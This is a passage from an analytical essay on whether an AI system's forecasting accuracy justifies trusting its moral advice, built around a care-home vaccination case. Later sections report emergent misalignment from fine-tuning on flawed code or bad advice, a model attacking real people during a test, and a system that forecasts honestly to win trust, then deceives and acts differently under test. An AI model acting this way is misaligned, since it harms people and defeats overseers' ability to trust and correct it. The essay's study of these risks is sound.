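Annette Rid and Wendler later proposed a "patient preference predictor" based on surveys of similar patients. In 2024 Brian Earp and colleagues proposed training a language model on material from the individual patient, such as their writing. Evidence on how well such systems predict real patients' choices is still hard to find, and there is no good basis yet for trusting their predictions over a relative's.

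A convincing test would need patients who can still speak for themselves, and it would need to compare the system's predictions with a simple rule. If 70% of patients with a condition refuse a feeding tube, predicting refusal for everyone is right 70% of the time without knowing anything about the individual. Patients also change their minds, so the tester should ask them again months later. If patients repeat only 80% of their earlier answers, a system that gets 75% right is doing very well.

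Attempts to imitate particular people in other areas have had mixed results. *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) reports a study in which "digital twins", models that imitate specific individuals, didn't reproduce those individuals' views. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (Madden, 2025) describes an earlier project that built such agents from interviews. The agents' answers to a general social survey matched the interviewees' answers almost as closely as the interviewees' own answers did when they were asked again. The interviews seem to explain the close match, since agents given only demographic details did worse. The resident with dementia can no longer give such an interview, so an agent could be built this way only if someone recorded one years ago.

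Accurately predicting that someone would consent is not the same as getting their consent, so a worker who would have agreed to the vaccine can still reasonably complain if the board relied on a forecast and never asked her. The resident's case is different because nobody can ask her any more, so a prediction by a relative or a system is the best anyone can do.

### Unusual people and sensitive subjects

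Madden also warns that simulated people are too alike. In several studies, their answers varied less than those of real respondents. This can make a forecast of resignations badly wrong, because the workers who resign are the ones who feel most strongly.

Suppose workers' opposition to the requirement averages 40 on a 100-point scale, with a standard deviation of 20, and anyone above 80 resigns. If opposition follows a bell curve, about 2.3% of the authority's 10,000 workers, or 230 people, would resign. A simulation with the right average but a standard deviation of 10 would predict no resignations, because 80 would be four standard deviations above the average instead of two. The director should therefore compare both the average and the spread of simulated answers with those from a real survey.

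Groups can also differ from the average. Bickley notes that GPT-4's predictions in the American survey experiments were somewhat more accurate for white and Republican samples. *The AI interviewer* cites a project that used GPT-4 to repeat 154 psychology experiments. GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, where an effect depends on another factor. For example, a leaflet might persuade nurses but annoy cleaners. A system could therefore be right about the workforce as a whole but wrong about who will bear the burden, and an adviser concerned with fairness needs to know both.

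Accuracy also depends on the subject matter. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (2025) tested predictions about economic experiments in real settings. *The AI interviewer* gives the overall accuracy as about 78% across 276 experiments, but accuracy was close to zero for 18% of the conclusions, which implies about 95% on the rest. So on the hard questions, the models gave the same wrong answer nearly every time rather than guessing. A director who asked the system 20 times and got the same answer each time might take that consistency as proof that the answer was right.

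The weak spots included experiments on ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas, subjects that moral advice often needs facts about. *Simulating Public Opinion* adds that accuracy was lower for studies about gender and for those outside the West. But accuracy can still be high on some of these subjects. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, asked GPT-4 to forecast a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the results, compared with 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 human experts. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so newer models may have fewer weak spots. The director can look for them by checking the system's accuracy separately for each group of workers, including recent arrivals from abroad.

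### Predicting moral judgments and judging well

Most tests of AI systems' moral competence also use ethical dilemmas. Testers typically give the model a short story, ask whether someone acted wrongly, and compare its answer with people's answers. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026) argues that such a test measures how well a model predicts human moral judgments, which is a different skill from making good ones. The paper compares this to arithmetic. Many people believe that multiplying a number always makes it bigger, so a system that perfectly predicted people's answers would repeat this mistake and would not be good at arithmetic. In terms of the three roles, testers score the model's predictions of approval but report the result as moral skill.

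*Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveys 69 papers that evaluate the moral competence of language models. All but one tested the models' verdicts, and 52 compared the verdicts with a reference standard, such as the judgments of crowd workers or experts. Only ten tested whether a verdict fell within the range that reasonable people could accept, and three tested whether a model could recognize when it needed more information.

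The criticism is right about contested questions, where a high score may show only that the model knows what the majority thinks. If 55% of raters say that compulsory vaccination is wrong, a model that agrees with them gets full marks and a model that agrees with the other 45% gets none, even though both views may be reasonable. The criticism has less force where nearly everyone agrees for good reason, and a low score on those questions is a bad sign. For example, a model that didn't condemn leaving a toddler to drown would be a poor adviser, and comparing its answers with people's would reveal this.

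Kilov and colleagues tried to test models' moral reasoning as well as their verdicts. They gave six models 12 published dilemmas and asked them to pick out the morally relevant facts, weigh them, explain why they mattered, reach a conclusion and say what else they would want to know. 590 people compared the models' answers with each other and with human answers. No model did significantly worse than the humans on any of the five tasks, even though the researchers had selected the best human answer to each dilemma.

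The second experiment used new scenarios that buried the relevant facts among irrelevant details. Several models now did significantly worse than people at finding the relevant facts. The published dilemmas had made this easier, because people who write short dilemmas leave out most irrelevant details. The models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so newer systems may do better. The criticism also still partly applies to the experiments, since they measured moral skill by what human raters preferred.

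A director who describes the care-home case in a paragraph has already chosen which facts to include, and may have left out the vaccination clause in the workers' contracts. Giving the system the contracts, the minutes of staff meetings and the workers' letters would test whether it can find that clause on its own.

The director can also check whether the system's verdict merely follows the majority by telling it that 70% of workers think the requirement is wrong, most of them because they falsely believe the vaccine causes infertility. A system that only predicts approval will tend to agree with the 70%. A better adviser would count their fear as a likely cause of resignations and a harm in itself, but wouldn't treat their opinion as a reason to think the requirement is wrong.

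## What a good prediction record shows about moral judgment

Suppose the system's forecasts have scored well for years, and the director's tests show that its verdicts change when the forecasts do. The director might now be inclined to trust its moral advice as a whole. Written out, the argument for doing so is:

1. The system predicts well.
2. Its recommendations depend on predictions of that kind.
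3. Its accuracy carries over to the case at hand.
4. Its values are sound.
5. So its recommendation deserves trust.

A scored prediction record supports the first claim, and changing a premise and asking the system again supports the second. Neither shows that the system will be accurate about the care homes or that its values are sound. Even if both were true, it isn't obvious that the conclusion would follow.

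### Accuracy on the question that matters

A prediction record averages over many questions, and the director's question may be harder than average. Suppose the system correctly answered 175 of 180 routine yes-or-no questions, but only 12 of 20 about controversial policies. Its overall accuracy is about 94% (187 of 200), but the relevant figure for compulsory vaccination is its 60% accuracy on controversial policies. Because that figure is based on only 20 questions, the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 40% to 80%.

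A system's accuracy in answering questions may also fail to carry over to its actions. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, examined an incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in which an Anthropic model tried to attack real people who had no part in the test it was taking. In simulated replays, the model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. It also often reasoned, on poor grounds, that its targets were simulated. A tester who only asked questions would have credited it with knowing about the harm. This matters more if the authority lets the system carry out its advice, for example by dismissing workers, than if the system only writes reports.

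A system that has forecast well on hundreds of subjects is still more likely to forecast well on a new one than a system that hasn't. But the director should check its score on similar questions, and be less confident if there are only a few.

### How far accuracy can raise confidence

Let F be the claim that the system's facts are reliable in the case at hand, and V the claim that its values are sound. Suppose the director starts by giving each a probability of 0.6, and a good record then raises F to 0.95. (For that, the record has to be about 13 times as likely to come from a reliable system as from an unreliable one.)

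If F and V are independent, the chance that both are true rises from 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 to 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57. Further forecasts could raise it to at most 0.60, because the director would still be unsure about the values even if certain of the facts.

But F and V may not be independent. A good record is also evidence of sound values if reliable systems are more likely to have them, and evidence against if they are less likely to. The table shows an example of each case, with V starting at 0.60 in every row.

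| Link between facts and values | P(V) if F is true | P(V) if F is false | Chance of both, before and after | P(V) after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.36 → 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Positive | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.42 → 0.665 | 0.69 |
| Negative | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.30 → 0.475 | 0.51 |

For example, with the positive link, the new probability of V is 0.95 × 0.70 + 0.05 × 0.45, or about 0.69. A negative link might arise if developers who worked hardest on forecasting neglected everything else.

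The chance that both claims are true rises in all three rows, so a good record is always some reason to trust the system more. But nearly all of the improvement comes from greater confidence in the facts. Even with the positive link, there is still about a one in three chance that the facts or the values are wrong, mostly because the director remains unsure about the values.

These numbers are invented, and the forecasting record can't show which row is closest to the truth. The director needs separate evidence about whether accurate systems tend to have sound values.

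### Prediction and goals

The best-known argument against a necessary link between predictive skill and good moral judgment is the orthogonality thesis. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, states that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit, in principle, on what its ultimate aims could be. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, so the thesis applies directly to a good forecaster. For example, an AI system whose only goal was to count the grains of sand on a beach would still benefit from accurate tide forecasts.

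A system could be superb at prediction and still lack whatever else it takes to grasp moral facts, even if there are moral facts that every fully rational agent would act on. Bostrom argues this in reply to the objection that a sufficiently intelligent system would discover what is right and then want to do it. His example, invented by the philosopher Derek Parfit, is an imaginary man who cares about his future pain in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to any pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. The man would choose agony on Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Many people would call him irrational, but he could forecast both pains perfectly.

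This seems right, but it is a claim about which minds are possible. Armstrong defends a narrower version in *General Purpose Intelligence*, also about what could exist. The thesis implies that accuracy doesn't guarantee sound values, but it is compatible with all three rows of the table. Developers don't choose goals at random from all possible goals. A company competent enough to build an excellent forecaster may also be better at giving its system the values it intended, which would produce a positive link. But the values it intended may not be good.

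### What happens to models trained on bad advice

There is some experimental evidence of a link in language models. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned (further trained) OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. The model then gave malicious or otherwise unacceptable answers 20% of the time to a selected set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model never did. In one example, it suggested that a user who was fed up with their husband hire a hitman. The researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

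Training a model on false advice has the same effect as training it on flawed code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers about health, law, car maintenance and five other subjects. A model trained only on wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme when asked for quick ways to make money. Models trained on correct answers in the same subjects showed no such change. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports the same effect in a small open model, OLMo 3 7B. After training on wrong advice about cars, careers or education, over 40% of the model's answers were misaligned, though over 95% had been fine before.

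Wang and colleagues think that models learn to imitate many kinds of character, including malicious ones, from the text they first train on. Training on bad advice strengthens a character who would give it, along with that character's other habits. The researchers found a pattern of internal activity that they call a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made ordinary GPT-4o malicious, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. This is good evidence that the pattern helps cause the bad behavior, but according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), it is still an open question why such narrow training has such broad effects.

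These experiments support a partial link. If a system has learned to mislead people about cars, the director has reason to worry about its values too. But most bad forecasts come from ignorance, and the experiments provide much less evidence about those. When Betley and colleagues trained a model on the same flawed code, but in response to users who asked for the flaws (for a class, say), it didn't become broadly misaligned. They suspect that the assistant's apparent intention matters, not just the content of its answers. If so, a system that forecasts 300 resignations because it knows little about care homes isn't showing bad values. Mixing in ordinary training data also easily weakens the effect. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), where half of the fine-tuning data was ordinary conversation, only one of six models became significantly misaligned.

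Accurate forecasts don't imply sound values, though the director would like to make that reverse inference. A system can acquire bad values in ways that have nothing to do with false advice. The models trained on correct advice also didn't improve; they started out well behaved and stayed that way.

The closest thing to evidence for the converse is an experiment by Wang and colleagues. They took a GPT-4o that had become malicious through training on flawed code and trained it briefly on correct health advice. Its rate of misaligned answers fell to 0.5%. So training on accurate advice can improve a model's conduct, at least when it reverses a recent change in a model that used to behave well. The researchers warn that other kinds of misalignment may be harder to remove.

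Other results show that a single model's conduct can worsen without its accuracy falling. When Wang and colleagues strengthened the toxic persona in GPT-4o, it recommended more illegal acts but made no more factual errors. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a similar result for honesty. Training Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice raised its share of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7% and lowered its score on a test of honesty from 56.3% to 46.2%. The researchers then adjusted its internal activity to make it more honest. Its honesty score rose to 79.4%, far higher than before the training, but 24.2% of its answers were still misaligned. Honesty isn't the same as accuracy, since an honest system can be mistaken, but a director who saw only the honesty scores would have judged this the best version of the model.

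All of these studies also measure values crudely, by checking whether a model's output praises crime or supports enslaving humanity. A model could pass every time and still give far too little weight to the pressure on care workers.

### Good reasoners and good judges

*Moral reasoning performance determines epistemic peerdom* (McAuliffe and McCullough, 2019) reviews evidence that reasoning ability and moral views are related in people. Children who scored higher on intelligence tests at age 10 were more likely at 30 to support equality for women at work and to reject racism, even after researchers controlled for education. People who do well on tests of moral reasoning volunteer more, and criminal offenders do worse on these tests than other people.

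Part of this evidence is circular as an independent check, because it shows that intelligent people have better moral judgment only if we assume that the views they tend to hold are better. Nearly everyone will agree that less racist views are better. But the same research found that intelligent children grew up to be less keen on retributive punishment, and whether that is an improvement is the sort of question people want a moral expert to answer. McAuliffe and McCullough also point out that intelligent people can use their ability to rationalize what they already want to believe, and that they tend to be more prejudiced against some groups, such as Christians and the military. None of the studies they cite measured forecasting.

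Lohmar's *Future Selves and Present Moral Philosophers* (2021) gives a more direct argument that facts help moral judgment. People who face a hard moral decision usually gather information, look for biases, compare similar cases and talk to people they respect, which would be odd if they didn't expect to judge better afterwards. But Lohmar also imagines someone deciding how much to give to charity who already knows as much about charities as any moral philosopher. She could still improve by thinking for longer, reading the arguments and hearing objections. If that is right, factual knowledge is only one part of good moral judgment. A forecasting record measures factual knowledge, and perhaps also the habit of looking for one's own biases, which helps with the other parts too.

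In *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog describes Carl Shulman's proposal for using whatever prediction and moral judgment have in common. Developers would train a range of very capable AI systems to reason in different ways, for example by relying more or less on intuition, or by preferring simpler theories. They would test the systems on questions with checkable answers in mathematics, science and forecasting, and then put moral questions to those that did best.

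This would probably be better than choosing a system at random, because some mistakes, such as ignoring how many people a problem affects, harm both forecasts and moral judgments. But Bentham's Bulldog, who likes the plan, concedes that reasoning well may not be enough without the right starting intuitions. Two systems could reason the same way and make identical forecasts, even if one treated pressure on a worker as being as bad as 0.01 of a death and the other as 0.02. They would score equally in the competition but give the health authority opposite advice. Adding moral questions with agreed answers would help eliminate systems with terrible starting points, but it wouldn't distinguish between these two systems.

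### How political agreement distorts judgments of skill

The argument so far depends on the director reading the record correctly. People find this difficult when they know a source's politics. Marks, Copland and colleagues (2019), in *Epistemic spillovers*, had Americans sort coloured shapes into "blaps" and "not blaps". No rule separated the two, so participants could only guess. Between shapes, they said whether they agreed with political statements. After each answer, they saw the answer of one of four algorithms presented as earlier participants.

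Two of these sources agreed with the participant on 80% of the political statements, and two on only 20%. Within each pair, one source was right about 80% of the shapes and the other about 50%. After every shape, participants saw whether the source had been right. They later rated each source's competence at the shape task from 0 to 100.

| Source | First experiment (97 people) | Second experiment (101 people) |
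|---|---|---|
| Agreed on politics, accurate | 75 | 72 |
| Agreed on politics, guessing | 69 | 67 |
| Disagreed on politics, accurate | 63 | 62 |
| Disagreed on politics, guessing | 56 | 58 |

In both experiments, participants rated a source that was guessing but shared their politics above an accurate source that didn't. In the first, they also chose to consult the like-minded guesser more often (30% of the time, against 24% for the accurate source), even though they had been told that accuracy could earn them a bonus. In the second, they again chose the guesser more often, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

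Board members will therefore tend to overrate the system's forecasts if they like its moral views and underrate them if they don't. The board can avoid much of this bias by having someone calculate the system's Brier score instead of relying on members' impressions.

A good forecasting record might also lead people to overrate a system's values, which would be the more dangerous mistake here. There is little sign of this so far. In experiments by Marks and colleagues, accuracy about shapes didn't make participants see a source with different politics as more like themselves. *Disagreement Spillovers* (2024) found that disagreeing with a source about abortion or transgender rights affected how persuasive people found it on economic policy, but found little evidence of the reverse effect. These results may not carry over to an AI system with years of published scores, because people in these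 studies weren't knowingly judging one.

### Checking advisers by what happens to their advisees

A forecasting record tests moral advice indirectly at best. A more direct test would be to see how life goes for people who follow the advice. According to a philosophical proposal published in 2021, this is the independent check that McGrath thought was missing.

Suppose a man who has fallen out with most of his family asks a friend what to do, and she tells him to apologize to his sister and stop lying to his parents. He does, and his family life gets much better over the next few months, though nothing else important changes. Given what everyone knows about families, that is some evidence that her advice was correct. If the same thing happens to most of the people she advises, the best explanation may be that she has moral knowledge. Seeing that the man's life has improved takes only elementary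 moral judgment, so people who need a moral expert could still check an adviser's record this way.

Good moral advice can make life worse for the person who takes it. A nurse who reports her employer's fraud may lose her job, and an adviser who told her to keep quiet would seem to have the better record. The proposal's defender accepts that the morally right choice is often not the best one for the person making it, so the check can't count only benefits to the person advised. But if the tester also counts what happens to the patients, the employer and the nurse's colleagues, someone has to decide how much each of them matters. In the care-home case, the director might follow the advice and get promoted, but that wouldn't show whether the advice was right.

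It is also hard to show that nothing else important changed. People often ask for advice when they are already ready to change, or when things are so bad that they are likely to improve anyway. This problem is easier to solve when the adviser is an AI system rather than a friend, because a system may advise thousands of people. A tester could randomly assign users to one of two systems and compare the two groups' lives a year later.

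But randomization can't settle what counts as a better life. Cholbi, who named the credentials problem, argues that the conditions for being a moral expert can't be stated without relying on moral theory. For example, if deaths in the care homes fall after the requirement takes effect, people who object to compulsion on principle won't see this as confirming the advice.

Checking what happens when people follow a system's advice is most useful where every plausible moral theory would judge the results the same way. If people who follow the advice regularly end up friendless, frightened or in prison without having helped anyone, the system is a bad moral adviser. For a contested policy, checking the results mostly repeats the test of the factual premises.

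### Accuracy as a way to gain trust

A system might forecast honestly because it has good values, or because being trusted would help it achieve something else. According to Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, some intermediate aims, such as staying in operation, are useful for almost any final goal. Being trusted is plausibly one of them, so systems with many different goals could have a reason to forecast honestly.

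This weakens the evidence that a good record provides about values. Suppose again that the director gives a 0.6 chance that the system's values are sound, and that a system with sound values has a 90% chance of building a good record. Suppose also that half of the systems with unsound values would try to win trust, and would do equally well, while the other half would be careless about the truth and have only a 30% chance. On average, an unsound system then has a 60% chance of a good record, and the probability that the values are sound rises to

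(0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.6) ≈ 0.69

If every unsound system tried to win trust, the chance of a good record would be 90% whether a system was sound or unsound, and the probability would stay at 0.60 however many forecasts came true. Even in the first case, the unsound systems with a good record are a more worrying group than the unsound systems at the start, because three quarters of them are seeking trust, up from half.

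A thousand accurate forecasts wouldn't rule out such a system, because it could forecast accurately until the one decision where a false forecast would achieve the most. Nobody knows how likely this is, and an accurate system shouldn't be presumed deceptive. With little effort, the authority can keep scoring forecasts after it has come to trust the system, particularly those behind the authority's biggest decisions, and ask a system from a different developer for the same forecasts. A system may also behave differently when it suspects a test, and AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make systems possible to monitor are weakening.

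### Sound values don't settle the verdict

Suppose the director somehow became certain that the system's facts were reliable and its values sound. Whether its recommendation would then have to be right depends on what "sound" means.

If "sound" means "reasonable", more than one set of values can be sound. Weights of 0.01 and 0.02 on pressure may both be reasonable, so two systems with equally reliable facts could still give opposite advice. The director might trust either system to give advice worth considering, but that isn't a reason to do what one of them recommends.

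If "sound" means "exactly right", or close enough to give the right verdict, the conclusion follows, as long as the system considers all the options and combines its premises correctly. But under that definition, 0.6 was a generous starting probability. A system that finds murder abhorrent and cares about care workers has reasonable values, but it would take much more evidence to show that the weight it gives to their discomfort is right to within 0.005 of a life.

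The figures in the table, which give the probability that both F and V are true, measure how likely the system is to have good grounds for its advice, not how likely the advice is to be right. A system with bad forecasts and strange values can still recommend the best option by luck, or because the best option is obvious.

### Why a bad record counts for more

The system's argument for a recommendation fails if any one of its decisive premises is false. A bad record on those premises can therefore be more conclusive than a good one. Suppose F and V are independent. If a good record raises F to 0.95, the chance that the system has good grounds is still only 0.57. If a bad record lowers F to 0.05, the chance is 0.03, and the director can be almost certain that the argument fails without forming any view about the system's values.

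This applies only to errors that could change the verdict. Suppose the system usually forecasts twice as many resignations as actually occur. That is a poor record, but correcting for it strengthens the recommendation. With 150 resignations instead of 300, the model predicts 2.5 deaths from understaffing, and the score rises from +5 to +7.5. If the system usually forecasts a third of the true number, the corrected figure is 900 and the score falls to −5. A tester therefore needs to know the direction and size of past errors as well as their number. Failed forecasts about share prices or elections shouldn't count for much if the system has forecast staff turnover well.

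Even a fatal error doesn't settle whether the requirement is right. A bad prediction record also shows little about the system's values, unless its errors look like attempts to mislead. With the positive link in the table, lowering F to 0.05 would lower V from 0.60 to about 0.46. That drop would be too large for a system whose forecasts miss in both directions because it has had no data on care homes. It would be more reasonable if the system underestimated resignations whenever it favoured a policy and overestimated them whenever it opposed one, especially if its forecasts were accurate when nobody mentioned the policy decision.
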